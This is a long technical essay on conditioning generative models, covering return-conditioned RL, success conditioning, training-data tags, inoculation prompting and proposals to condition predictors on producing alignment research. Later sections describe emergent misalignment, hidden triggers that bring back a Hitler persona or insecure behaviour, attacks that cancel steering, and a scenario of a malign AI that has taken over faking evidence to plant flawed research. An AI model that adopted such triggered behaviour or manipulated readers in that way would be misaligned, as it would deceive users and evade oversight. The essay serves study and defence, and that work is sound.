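Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the ideal result of this training as

P(action given state and target) = P(action given state) × P(target given state and action) / P(target given state).

All the probabilities on the right-hand side of the formula describe the recorded games. If no recorded game reached the target score, the formula becomes 0/0, which is undefined. Unlike a textbook page about seven dimensions, which is only improbable, an unseen score has probability zero in the data. Training therefore does not determine how the model should respond, and its response depends on how the particular network generalises.

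*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) compares a simple network with a Decision Transformer on a simulated two-legged walker. When most of the recorded runs were poor, the simple network followed the target score up to roughly the best recorded score, then did much worse as the target rose further. The Decision Transformer's performance stayed steady.

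The researchers suspected that the transformer was ignoring impossible targets, which it could do because the target was a separate token, so they merged the target and the state into one token. The modified model followed the target more closely, but its performance fell quickly when the target was higher than any score in the data. The original model seems to have remained stable because it ignored such targets.

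The repair gives high-scoring runs more weight in training. For the simple network, it also takes some of the best runs, raises their targets above the highest recorded score, and trains the network to choose the actions recorded in those runs. Average performance rose by 18% for the simple network and 8% for the Decision Transformer. This training teaches the network to respond to an unseen score by imitating the best recorded runs rather than surpassing them.

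*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) reports that people still commonly set the first target above the theoretical maximum, and that targets that are too high or too low generally harm performance.

### Scores that depend on luck

Suppose a player can choose a safe action that always earns 5, or a risky one that earns 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The risky action earns 2 on average. In the training data, players chose each action half the time, so they earned 3.5 on average.

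In every record with a payoff of 10, the player took the risky action. A model conditioned on 10 therefore always takes the risky action and earns 2 on average, less than the players it learned from. More data would not help, because the safe action never yields 10. Conditioning on 5 would lead the model to choose the safe action, but the user would have to know that 5 is the best reliable payoff.

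In some games, no target makes the model always choose the best action. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a choice between two actions that can each win or lose. Suppose the good action wins 90% of the time but players in the training data chose it only 10% of the time, while the bad action wins 10% of the time and players chose it 90% of the time. Each action then accounts for half of the wins, so a model conditioned on winning picks each one half the time and wins 50% of its games. That is much better than the players' 18%, but always choosing the good action would win 90%.

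Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) prove in *You Can't Count on Luck* that, with unlimited data, a model can achieve a target reliably if and only if knowing that a recorded game reached the target reveals nothing about how its chance events turned out. A payoff of 5 meets this condition, but a payoff of 10 does not, because it reveals that the gamble succeeded.

Their repair, ESPER, replaces actual scores with averages:

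1. One network sorts the recorded games into groups according to how the player behaved. A second network tries to predict the game's next state with the help of the group label, and training penalises the first network if the label helps.
2. A third network learns the average return of each group.
3. The model learns to predict actions from these averages.

The groups in the invented example would be safe play, with an average of 5, and risky play, with an average of 2. A user who asks for the highest available value now gets the safe action. On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random, the Decision Transformer won about 57% of games and ESPER 81%. Increasing the data twentyfold, to 5 million frames, did not improve the Decision Transformer.

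### When the method finds the best policy

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a guarantee that holds under three conditions:

- From every starting state, at least a share α of the recorded games have exactly the target return.
- At each step, the game departs from its usual response to an action with probability at most ε.
- The program subtracts each reward from the target as the game goes on.

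If a game has H steps and each pays between 0 and 1, the model's average return falls short of the target by at most

ε(1/α + 2)H².

Given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to learn the exact probabilities, the method recovers the best policy when ε is 0 and the target is the highest return achievable from the start.

The guarantee weakens quickly when outcomes are partly random. In a ten-step game with a maximum score of 10, whose target occurs in 1% of records, an ε of 1 in 10,000 limits the shortfall to about 1 point. With an ε of 1 in 1,000, the limit is 10.2 points, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the maximum score.

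The requirement that the target occur in the data can be just as restrictive. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a game without chance events in which the number of records needed grows as 10^(H/2), where H is the number of steps. With 20 steps, that is ten billion. They also show that the method cannot in general combine a good beginning from one record with a good ending from another. Conventional methods can, because they learn a value function, an estimate of the reward that will follow from each action. So the guarantee does not cover targets higher than any score in the data, which are what make return conditioning attractive.

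### Targets that have little effect

Even a target well within the range of the data may hardly influence the model. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) trained a Decision Transformer to control a simulated four-legged robot and gave it several targets. The robot far exceeded all of them and did not slow down as the remaining target fell to zero and below. The network's first attention layer gave most of its weight to the robot's state and very little to the target.

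Tanaka and colleagues gave the target return its own attention layer and used the target to rescale the other inputs directly. These changes reduced the average difference between requested and actual returns by 44.6% on simulated robots and 65.5% on Atari games.

Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, found that several newer models still behaved almost the same on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, regardless of the return requested. This conflicts with the 2021 results, in which the Decision Transformer matched its HalfCheetah targets almost perfectly. The range of targets may explain part of the difference. Tanaka and colleagues kept to returns that were common in the data and measured fairly small errors on one HalfCheetah dataset, whereas Yang and Zhang apparently used the benchmark's full range, which includes returns that weak datasets rarely contain.

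Their own fix adds a value function. During training, they randomly raise or lower the target and penalise the model if the estimated value of its action moves in the opposite direction. Across nine datasets, their model's typical error was 9.0 points on a scale where an expert scores 100, compared with 21.4 for the Decision Transformer and 18.6 for Tanaka's model.

A model that uses a value function can still miss its target. Two earlier methods pushed every action towards the highest value, even when the user asked for less, so they got good scores but had errors above 32. The method in *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by generating several candidate actions and choosing the one whose estimated value is closest to the target.

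### Why success conditioning changes too little

A simpler condition than a score is success. Developers often have a language model attempt many problems, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the model to imitate them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, analyses what such training achieves when the model learns the successful behaviour exactly:

new probability of an action = old probability × success rate after that action / overall success rate.

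Russo proves that this solves an optimisation problem. The new policy maximises an estimate of the gain in success rate, subject to a limit on how far it may move from the old policy. The chi-squared divergence measures the distance moved. For a single choice, it is

χ² = Σ old probability × (new probability / old probability − 1)².

The data automatically determine how far the policy can move from the old one. This limit equals the action-influence, which measures how much the success rate varies between the old policy's actions, relative to the average. If these actions all succeed about equally often, the policy barely changes.

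Russo's example has two actions with success rates of 49.5% and 50.5%, and an old policy that picks each half the time. Success conditioning produces a new policy that picks the better action 50.5% of the time, which raises the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Always choosing the better action would give 50.5%, so success conditioning achieves only 1% of the possible gain. The relative gain, the distance moved and the action-influence are all 0.0001, and Russo proves that they must be equal.

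The formula also limits how much more likely a rare action can become. If the overall success rate is 50%, no action's probability can more than double. If the old policy tried an action once in 1,000 attempts, the new policy will try it only twice in 1,000, even if the action always succeeds.

A prompt asking for success corresponds to only one round of conditioning, and repeated rounds can achieve much more. In the earlier game, where players chose the good action only 10% of the time, conditioning on a win raises that share to 50%. If the new policy then plays more games and the developer trains on its wins, the share rises to 90%, and another round raises it to almost 99%.

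Russo also proves that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate. This holds for the gamble that pays 10, where conditioning on 10 raises the chance of getting 10 from 10% to 20%. The average payoff falls, but the definition of success didn't include it. A better definition would count each game as a success with probability equal to its payoff divided by 10. The model would then choose the safe action 71% of the time and earn about 4.1 on average, compared with 3.5 in the data.

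This definition is safe but cautious, and a stricter one can work better up to a point. Russo simulates 100 actions. One reliably yields about 0.9, while the other 99 have volatile payoffs averaging 0.5. Counting only fairly high payoffs as successes helps the model find the reliable action. If the threshold is too high, the model favours volatile actions that occasionally yield even more.

*π∗0.6* (2025) describes a robot model conditioned on a yes/no signal for whether an action is better than a value function expected, instead of on a total score. "Yes" occurs often in the training data, so asking for it does not mean conditioning on an event of probability zero. Its developers could have strengthened the condition with the guidance formula that image generators use, but they warn that high guidance weights can lead to aggressive behaviour. Instead, they adjust how good an action must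 be to count as a "yes".

### Prompts that ask for an expert

A prompt that begins "written by a world expert" also asks for a better result than usual. For a model that conditions exactly, the same formula gives

P(text given expert) = P(text) × P(expert given text) / P(expert).

An "expert" label can multiply the probability of any text by at most 1/P(expert), because P(expert given text) is at most 1. If the model assigns a 1% probability to an expert having written the text that follows, the label can raise the probability of a brilliant argument from one in a million to at most one in 10,000. This limit depends on what the model would write without the label, not on the best text in its training data, so a capable model could still write something better than that text. The limit need not hold for a post-trained assistant, which may treat the label as an instruction to write better.

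Experts wrote many of the documents that language models learn from, so a prompt that asks for expert work sets a condition that occurs in the training data. A prompt that asks for a proof by someone far better than any human mathematician is closer to asking for a score higher than any in that data. The model may produce a better proof, but it may also write fiction about a genius, much as it may invent a newspaper when asked for one from 2050.

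The luck problem applies only partly to text generation. Russo treats text generation as free of lucky transitions because adding a word to a text always produces the same longer text, whereas the same action in a game can lead to different states. Luck can still affect who fits a label. For example, "by the analyst who predicted the crash" favours people who make bold predictions, including those who were right by chance. The label "world expert" depends partly on reputation, so it may bring out a confident tone as well as sound reasoning.

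A language model also lacks the updated target that the Decision Transformer receives after every action. The expert label stays at the start of the prompt while the text grows. If the model makes a beginner's mistake, the mistake is evidence that no expert wrote the text, and the rest may get worse, as Codex's code did after faulty examples.

The user can easily test whether the label has any effect by requesting several levels, as with target returns. These might be a beginner, a competent professional and a world expert. Someone who doesn't know which level was requested for each answer then grades them. If the grades do not rise with the level requested, the label is not improving the answers. If only the tone changes, developers may need to teach the model what the label means, for instance by adding quality tags to its training data.

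## Training a model to obey a condition

A prompt fixes only the opening words of a text, but many useful conditions concern the whole text. For example, a publisher may want explanations that contain no factual errors and that most twelve-year-olds can follow. A prompt can ask for these properties but cannot guarantee them, because the request is only one more piece of evidence about the text that should follow.

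Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, can impose such a condition directly if someone can check whether a finished text meets it. The developer has the model write many texts and uses reward training, as described earlier, to favour the ones that pass. With a large enough reward, this amounts to conditioning the model on the property, because only passing texts keep any noticeable probability and their relative probabilities stay the same. Fine-tuning can also imitate any prompt by rewarding texts that begin with the prompt's words, but a prompt cannot enforce a rule about a whole text.

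In practice, training can only strengthen a property that the model's answers already show occasionally. If one answer in 20 passes the check, 1,000 attempts yield about 50 training examples. If one in a million passes, they will almost certainly yield none. A user who cannot train the model can get the same result by generating answers and discarding the failures, which takes about 20 attempts per kept answer at the one-in-20 rate. Fine-tuning does most of this work once, in advance.

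The examples also rarely determine a single condition. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on textbook pages in which the field of a point charge falls with the sixth power of the distance. The model could learn that space has seven dimensions, that this one formula has changed, or that its readers want wrong physics. All three fit the pages but lead to different answers to other questions, such as how planets move. A prompt can be just as ambiguous, but its user can read and reword it, whereas nobody can read the condition that a fine-tuned model has learned.

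### Labels in the training data

Developers can make a condition more explicit by writing it next to the text it describes, from the beginning of training. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used an automatic classifier to score every sentence in the training data for offensive language, then put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of each sentence according to its score. To get inoffensive text from the finished model, they started the prompt with the "good" tag, much as a user of the Decision Transformer sets a high target return.

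The average toxicity score of the model's output was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with tags. The models were very small by today's standards, with only 124 million parameters. Deleting the worst documents was also effective, but in tests on personal information and code style it reduced general ability more than any other method. With tags, a model can learn about a subject from a badly written or offensive page without imitating the page.

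Starting early in training helped. In the test on personal information, models that saw tags throughout training produced about 1.3 items, such as email addresses, per 1,000 characters, compared with 1.8 for the best method that started using the scores halfway through. The tags did not fully protect the models against hostile users, though. When an AI adversary searched for prompts that provoked bad output, the models' scores kept getting worse over ten rounds.

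These tags are ordinary tokens that the models learned to predict along with the words, so a model could write a "bad" tag partway through its answer and then continue with the kind of text that tag marks. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes preventing this by setting the probability of the "bad" tag to zero while the model writes. A developer would also have to stop users from typing the tag.

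Web addresses are easier to obtain as labels, because most collections of web text already include them. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that puts each document's domain name in front of it for the first 90% of training and leaves it out for the last 10%, called the cooldown. Without the cooldown, the model came to depend on the addresses. On one set of school science questions, it answered 28.8% correctly when the prompt had no address, compared with 42.7% for an ordinary model.

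With the cooldown, a model with 1.6 billion parameters matched the average test score of an ordinary model trained on 50% more data. Each result comes from a single training run. The addresses also worked as conditions. The model answered 54.7% of a set of common-sense questions correctly without an address, 60.9% with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts. Addresses invented by the researchers, such as one for a fact quiz, also improved its scores, so the model had learned more than a list of known sites. But when the prompt already contained five worked examples, suitable addresses added only 0.5 points on average, probably because the examples already showed what kind of text should follow.

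Training with labels can also harm a model that is later used without them. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, studied this with artificial languages, where they could control what a label revealed. Each sentence came from one of 32 grammars, formed by choosing between two sets of rules at each of five levels. When training included labels, half of the sentences carried them, and the labels named the rules at some or all of the levels. The researchers gave each model the beginning of a sentence without labels and checked whether it completed the sentence grammatically.

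| Tags during training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| For three levels | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| For all five levels | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

With only five tokens to go on, the models that had trained with tags for three or five levels almost always failed. With longer prompts, tags for three levels gave a small advantage and complete tags gave practically none. The reason becomes clearer if we write out what a model has to do when it receives no label:

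P(next word given text) = Σ P(next word given text and source) × P(source given text).

The sum is over all the sources the text might come from, which in this experiment are the grammars. Tags make it easier to learn what text each source produces. But a model that is often given the source in a tag gets less practice at recognising it from the text alone. This hardly matters when a long prompt makes the source obvious, but it can ruin the answer to a short prompt.

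Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found a milder version of this with real web text. Training with URLs raised a model's average score by 1.1 points when the prompt included five worked examples, but by only 0.2 points when it included none. Topic and quality labels did not speed up training. Topic labels were still useful for steering, since a fitting label raised the average score of the model trained with them from 46.7% to 47.5%. Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the gain from the cooldown schedule, possibly because they used different data and tests. They got better results by mixing in unlabelled documents throughout training.

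### A separate channel for the condition

When a model has to infer the source from the text, anyone who can add to the text can influence the inference. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to the source being an encyclopedia article and 10% to it being a forum post, and that the next word is "lol" with probability 0.1% in the article and 5% in the post. The overall probability of "lol" is then 0.59%. If a few chatty sentences swap the probabilities of the two sources, it rises to 4.5%. If something outside the text fixes the source as an encyclopedia, it stays close to 0.1%. A tag at the start of the prompt only partly fixes the source, because the tag is part of the same text and later text can contradict it.

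Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, built a model called Mancelle-3B that receives its conditions separately from the text. They trained it as follows:

1. Split the training documents into segments of about 256 tokens.
2. Describe each segment with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal state into many features, such as topics and styles. The researchers used one made for Gemma 3 4B. They discarded unclear features and merged similar ones, which reduced 65,536 features to 844 groups.
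3. Splice segments together so that the preceding text becomes a poorer guide to what comes next.
4. For each segment, list some of the features it contains and some that it lacks. One part of the network, the encoder, reads only this list.
5. Train the other part, the decoder, to predict the segment's words from the preceding text and the encoder's output. The decoder can read what the encoder produces but cannot change it.
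6. Train the decoder to predict the features of the following segment as well, so that the model can fill in the list when no user does.

The list contains information about words that the model has not yet predicted, so the model makes fewer errors if it relies on the list. The splicing increases this benefit. After training, a user can control the model with the same list. The user can describe a concept in one sentence, which a small additional network translates into features, or derive the features from examples with and without the concept.

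An AI judge tested the control by rating how strongly each reply expressed a requested concept, on a scale from 0 to 2, and how good the reply was otherwise. Mancelle expressed the concepts more strongly than Pythia-2.8B, an open model of similar size, whether the researchers steered Pythia with prompts or with three other standard methods. But Pythia overtook Mancelle after extra training on replies that followed such requests in the prompt. Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B, which were trained on more than 20 times as much text, expressed the concepts about as strongly when given plain prompts and wrote better replies.

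The channel's advantage appeared when someone tried to cancel the condition through the text. After an automated search for wording that would cancel it, Mancelle kept about 90% of its concept score, the specially trained Pythia kept 85%, and Qwen with a plain prompt kept 26%. Stronger attacks on the input made the gap between Mancelle and Pythia considerably larger. But an attacker who could write directly into the network's internal state weakened the steering about as much in Mancelle as in ordinary models.

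Because these models differ in both data and design, a smaller experiment gives better evidence about the channel itself. Castillo and colleagues compared a 412-million-parameter version with an ordinary 399-million-parameter model trained on the same data. After the attacks on the input, the version with the channel still scored between 1.25 and 1.50, while the ordinary model scored at most 0.83.

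It is unclear how well the design would work in a much larger model. Mancelle-3B correctly answered 35.0% of the questions on a broad knowledge test, compared with 38.6% for Pythia and 57.0% for Qwen. The researchers think it scored lower than Pythia because they repeated its training data almost ten times to reduce the amount of labelling. Labelling enough text to avoid the repetition would take about half as much computing power as the training.

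The protection also depends on someone setting the features, because when the model fills in the list itself, it infers them from the text, and the text can influence the condition again. The tests measured only whether a concept appeared in the reply. A feature for higher-dimensional physics could keep a textbook page on topic, but the model would still have to work out that the field falls with the sixth power of the distance.

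### Tying unwanted behaviour to a prompt

Conditions can also keep a behaviour out of a model's default. Training data often teach a useful behaviour along with an unwanted one, and removing every affected example may leave too little data. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that leaves the examples as they are but adds a prompt asking for the unwanted behaviour. The developer drops this prompt after training.

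In the simplest experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used Spanish and capitals on other subjects too. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English if that sentence was absent, but still often used capitals. When the examples began with a similar sentence about capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

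A model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without saying so, may start to give hostile or dangerous answers on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues prevented almost all of this broader change in three datasets by putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of the training examples. The models still learned the narrow behaviour and showed it even without the prompt.

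Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt works by making the training examples less surprising. Suppose a model would answer in Spanish with probability 0.1% by default, but 99% after an instruction to speak Spanish. A Spanish answer then carries −ln 0.001, or about 6.9, nats of surprise without the instruction, and only 0.01 with it. Training changes the model to reduce this surprise, so training with the instruction should do little to make Spanish more probable in general.

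Two further experiments support this explanation. A prompt that resembled a working one but did not mention the flaw in the code gave no protection. After a model was taught that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" worked about as well as the explicit instruction. The evidence is not entirely consistent, because the corresponding prompt for Alice, who writes in capitals, had a much weaker effect.

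### How the learned boundary leaks

An inoculated model has still learned the unwanted behaviour, and the right prompt can bring it back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Every example came with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked the model for its name in the same format.

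Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. With inoculation, the models from seven of ten training runs did so at most 1% of the time when given no system prompt. Restoring the training prompt raised the figure to almost 100%. The system prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect in some runs but raised the figure to 90% in others, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back. With a differently worded inoculation prompt, the persona returned only when the later prompt was very similar to it, so a developer cannot use tests of one inoculation prompt to predict when the persona will return with another.

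The source of the training answers also matters. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. When this prompt was restored, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, but 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In the second case, harmless or opposite versions of the prompt no longer triggered any misalignment.

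Including written reasoning in the training answers lowered the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4% to 3.1%. The reasoning itself probably accounts for the smaller part of that drop, because training on the same answers with the reasoning deleted still lowered the rate to 6.3%. These findings may help explain why inoculation worked well at Anthropic, whose training uses the model's own answers and includes reasoning. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the company reported a 75% to 90% reduction in emergent misalignment and has begun using the method for Claude. However, its tests did not restore the inoculation prompt.

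Training can also teach a model to obey a condition that nobody wrote. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in ordinary tests, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for the answer as a piece of Python text.

A trigger that shares no words with everyday prompts might give a cleaner boundary. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried this with a new token with no previous meaning. They first trained a base model with 120 billion parameters on documents about AIs that misbehave in a "quarantine" mode, marked by the token, and behave well everywhere else. They then trained it, with the token in the system prompt, to give risky medical, financial and sports advice.

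Without the token, the finished model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model without any intervention. The rate of broader misalignment was 17%, compared with 41%. Ordinary inoculation prompting, which is much simpler, prevented more of the risky advice and about as much of the broader misalignment.

Some prompts without the new token still triggered the behavior. When the system prompt stated in ordinary English that the model was in "quarantine mode", the two rates rose to 51% and 37%, close to those of the model without any intervention. The words "sandbox" and "simulation" had a similar but smaller effect. Before the training on risky advice, none of these prompts had made any difference.

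In models that learned the advice through rewards, negating the prompt often failed to switch the misbehaviour off, although the results varied widely between runs. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the misbehaviour depends more on the token's presence than on its meaning in the sentence. English synonyms for the token often triggered the misbehaviour too, so it may depend on a group of associated words, regardless of how the sentence uses them. The smallest Pythia model made a similar mistake when it favoured London as Poland's capital after reading that the capital was *not* London.

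Adding more documents about the quarantine mode did not solve the problem. The rate of risky advice was lowest with 300 million tokens and rose again to 38% with 1.8 billion. The researchers suspect that the model learns the descriptions of misbehaviour more easily than the statement that such behaviour belongs only in quarantine.

A more promising repair includes training examples without the inoculation prompt. If every example contains the prompt, as in the usual method, the model never sees what it should do without it. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) took examples free of the unwanted behaviour, 5% of the data, and paired them with varied prompts that did not ask for that behaviour. Some of the prompts explicitly negated the inoculation prompt. The researchers repeated the clean examples until these made up a quarter of the training.

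This reduced leakage in all six experiments and on average preserved more of the wanted behaviour. Repeating the same clean examples with the inoculation prompt still attached helped less, so the varied prompts contributed to the improvement. The clean set has to be reliable, because leakage rose substantially when it contained some unwanted behaviour. An explicit request could still elicit the unwanted behaviour. To address this, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests further training that teaches the model to answer the restored inoculation prompt as it would answer without it.

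### Choosing between a prompt, a tag and a channel

A prompt is the obvious choice for a single unusual premise, such as a physics textbook for a seven-dimensional world. The training data contain no label for such a premise, and the user can spell out its consequences, check the result and reword the prompt within minutes. Fine-tuning is worth considering when a checker can recognise the property in a finished text and users will need it often enough to justify the training.

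Tags suit developers who train their own models and repeatedly need the same distinction, such as between reliable and unreliable sources. These developers should leave some of the training text unlabelled, test the model on short prompts without a tag, and prevent the model and its users from writing tags that the developers want to control. The last precaution is unnecessary if every user may choose the condition, as with topic labels.

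A separate channel makes most sense when the prompt includes text from people the developer does not trust. An assistant that summarises incoming email, for instance, should keep following its condition whatever the emails contain. Ordinary users cannot add a channel to an existing model, so for now they can only repeat the condition after the untrusted text and check the output.

Developers who train a condition into a model should test the model with the condition present, absent, paraphrased and negated, and with prompts in the format of the training data. The model trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations would have passed a test with ordinary questions. Only the request for Python text revealed the problem.

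## Conditioning a predictive model to produce safety research

Researchers have proposed using a predictive model to write a solution to the alignment problem, the problem of making advanced AI systems reliably do what people intend. Nobody has written such a solution, so they would condition the model on a description of a world in which somebody has, and the model would predict what that person wrote.

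### A textbook from the year 4000

Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* describes a counterfactual world in a prompt. In 2000, humanity bans research into more capable machine learning, classifies chips with more than 10,000 transistors as controlled substances and starts spending 2% of GDP on the alignment problem. The ban holds for 2,000 years. In 4000, researchers publish a textbook that claims to solve the problem and contains proofs, which other people and proof-checking machines confirm over the following century. The prompt ends with "The contents of the textbook are:", and the model continues from there.

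The ban gives the imagined researchers time and makes it unlikely that a hostile AI interferes with their work. Jermyn would also sample several versions of the textbook, each from a slightly different history, then compare them and check their proofs by computer.

A companion post, *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022), explains why this might be safer than building an AI that pursues a goal. A predictor ranks outcomes by likelihood rather than by how well they satisfy the request. If someone asks it for a lot of paperclips, it describes a person buying them in a shop, whereas a system that maximises paperclips might do anything, however harmful, to get more.

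All this assumes that the model remains a good model of the world whatever the user conditions it on. Jermyn wrote the post to answer a question by Hubinger, took the assumption from that question, and admitted at the end that much of the argument depends on it. If the assumption is false, or if the model cannot simulate long stretches of time, most of the promising uses become much less plausible.

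The experiments in earlier sections support that doubt. Models often failed to carry one changed fact through to its consequences, and this prompt changes 2,000 years of history. One reader of the post also questioned whether the model would simulate anything, since the AI system AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without simulating how it folds. If the model wrote the textbook by a similar shortcut, the 2,000 years in the prompt would provide no extra research time.

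### Predicting people who work without AI

Hubinger and colleagues worked out a fuller and more cautious version in 2023. They mainly advise having the model predict only humans, never other AI systems, because those systems might have harmful aims. This takes care, since good work is increasingly likely to come from an AI. An exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from human champions in 1990 and from a computer by 2022. When GPT-3.5 wrote an article on the future of AI, the article ended with a statement that an AI writer had written it.

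They therefore suggest conditions that make powerful AI less likely, such as a disaster that destroys the world's chip factories. They also consider a nuclear war that sets civilisation back but leaves enough safety researchers alive to continue their work. Users only want the text, so it doesn't matter if the researchers in that world could never put their solution into practice.

The model must also treat the text as real research. A post called "The Definitive Alignment Textbook" could be an April Fools' joke, so Hubinger and colleagues would add corroborating observations: the post is still there on other days, independent experts analyse it in detail, reliable newspapers report on it, and known researchers endorse it with cryptographic signatures.

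Source tags that give each training document's web address and date could serve some of the same purpose by letting users ask for a page from a particular research forum, dated in the future. Developers should never mislabel a training document, so that the model learns to treat the tags as accurate. A false date in a user's prompt does less harm, as long as the model has learned to predict its training data rather than prompts.

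In a small trial, a more detailed heading changed how GPT-3.5 described its text but did not elicit a solution to AI alignment. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", GPT-3.5 wrote that no single solution exists. When the heading also called the text a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote that the report "presents a full solution" and described what its sections would cover, without giving the solution. Hubinger and colleagues note that they could not tell whether this output was the model's best attempt.

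They also don't recommend asking for a full solution until a model is capable of finding one, because an excessive request adds risk without improving the research. They suggest listing conditions from likely to unlikely, working down the list, and stopping when the output no longer improves. The method can only produce what some group of people could have produced. They hope that this includes whatever a very capable team could do in about five years under perfect conditions, and that this would be enough to help align the next generation of models.

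### When the likeliest author is a malign AI

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (Lucassen and Hubinger, 2022) calls the main danger "simulation risk". A model asked for a very improbable text may predict one written by a malign AI that is manipulating its readers. This can happen even if no such AI exists, as long as the model gives its existence some probability.

Their reasoning is the same back inference as in the misprint example, with different suspects. Let m be the prior probability that a malign AI secretly controls the world described, c the probability that humans alone would produce the observations in the prompt, and f the probability that the AI would fake exactly those observations. Then

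P(malign AI given the observations) = mf / (mf + (1 − m)c).

Lucassen and Hubinger assume the AI always succeeds in faking the right evidence, so f is 1. The table uses an invented prior of 0.001 and also shows the result if the AI succeeds only one time in ten.

| Probability that humans meet the condition | Malign AI, perfect faking | Malign AI, fakes it 1 time in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9% | 1% |
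| 0.001 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.0001 | 91% | 50% |

In Lucassen and Hubinger's story, an AI that has already taken over stages a thousand years of human research. It expects people in another world, where it doesn't exist, to predict its world and copy out the results, so it could gain influence there by planting flawed research. Both this scenario and a complete solution to alignment appearing next year are far-fetched, and the model's prediction depends on their relative probability.

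Hubinger and colleagues consider a model's imitation of a superintelligent manipulator dangerous even if the model has only modest ability and imitates it badly. A human expert doing their best to act as such an AI would also fall short, but nobody should trust safety advice given in that role.

Corroborating observations make this problem worse, because an AI that can fake the textbook can also fake the reviews. Suppose that humans meet the original condition with probability 0.01, and that the user adds three observations, each of which would follow a genuine textbook half the time. The probability that humans meet the original condition and produce all three observations is only 0.00125. If a malign AI can fake everything perfectly, the probability that it is the source rises from 9% to 44%. The extra evidence rules out jokes and fiction but makes manipulation more likely.

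Predicting further into the future is also riskier, because someone in the predicted world may build a malign AI before the research is finished. Predicting ten years of history is therefore safer than predicting a thousand. Users can't avoid this risk by predicting five years of research, pasting the results into a new prompt as if they existed today, and predicting five more. Five years of progress appearing overnight is much less probable than the same progress over five years, so each round makes the condition less probable.

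Making several short predictions in parallel avoids that problem, but each prediction carries its own risk of coming from a malign AI. If that risk is 9% and independent for each prediction, ten predictions have a 61% chance of including at least one from a malign AI. The total risk is lower if the model already assigns a probability near 0 or 1 to such an AI existing, because then the predictions tend to be all safe or all unsafe.

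A high risk can still be worth taking if the alternative is worse. Suppose a plan would succeed in the real world with probability 0.01. Predicting a world in which it succeeded gives a human author 91% of the time, so under Lucassen and Hubinger's assumptions the chance of success rises from 1% to 91%. They derive a lower limit for c, below which users should do something else:

c > (odds of a malign AI) × (odds of success by other means).

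With the invented prior, the limit is about 0.001 if other means have a 50% chance of succeeding, and about 0.0001 if they have a 10% chance. These probabilities must be the model's own. If a user thinks a nuclear war is fairly likely but the model assigns it almost no probability, the condition is riskier than it looks.

The calculation also treats any solution by human authors as correct. A prompt can only include the fact that experts endorsed the textbook, and experts make mistakes. If they endorse two wrong solutions for every right one, the 91% falls to 30%. Jermyn suggested giving a simulated researcher a record of 132 proved theorems, which makes overconfidence a less likely explanation of the researcher's claims. Machine-checked proofs would help more, but Hubinger and colleagues note that people know how to formally verify almost nothing they want from a powerful AI.

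### How much depends on perfect faking

In a comment on Lucassen and Hubinger's post, Jermyn objected that the argument depends heavily on the assumption of perfect faking. An AI that has to guess what people in another world will put in their prompts may guess wrong, and the last column of the table shows how much wrong guesses would help. Jermyn proposed making the guess harder by preparing ten equally good conditions and choosing one at random, so that f is at most 0.1.

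Lucassen replied with a small example. The conditions have to be mutually exclusive, because otherwise the AI could make them all come true. In the example there are four such conditions, and humans would meet each with probability 1/8. If the user picks one at random, the AI has arranged the right one with probability 1/4, so the evidence favours the AI by 2 to 1. If the user instead conditions on any one of the four being true, humans meet this with probability 1/2 and the AI with certainty, so the ratio is still 2 to 1. Picking a condition at random therefore achieves no more than using a vaguer condition would.

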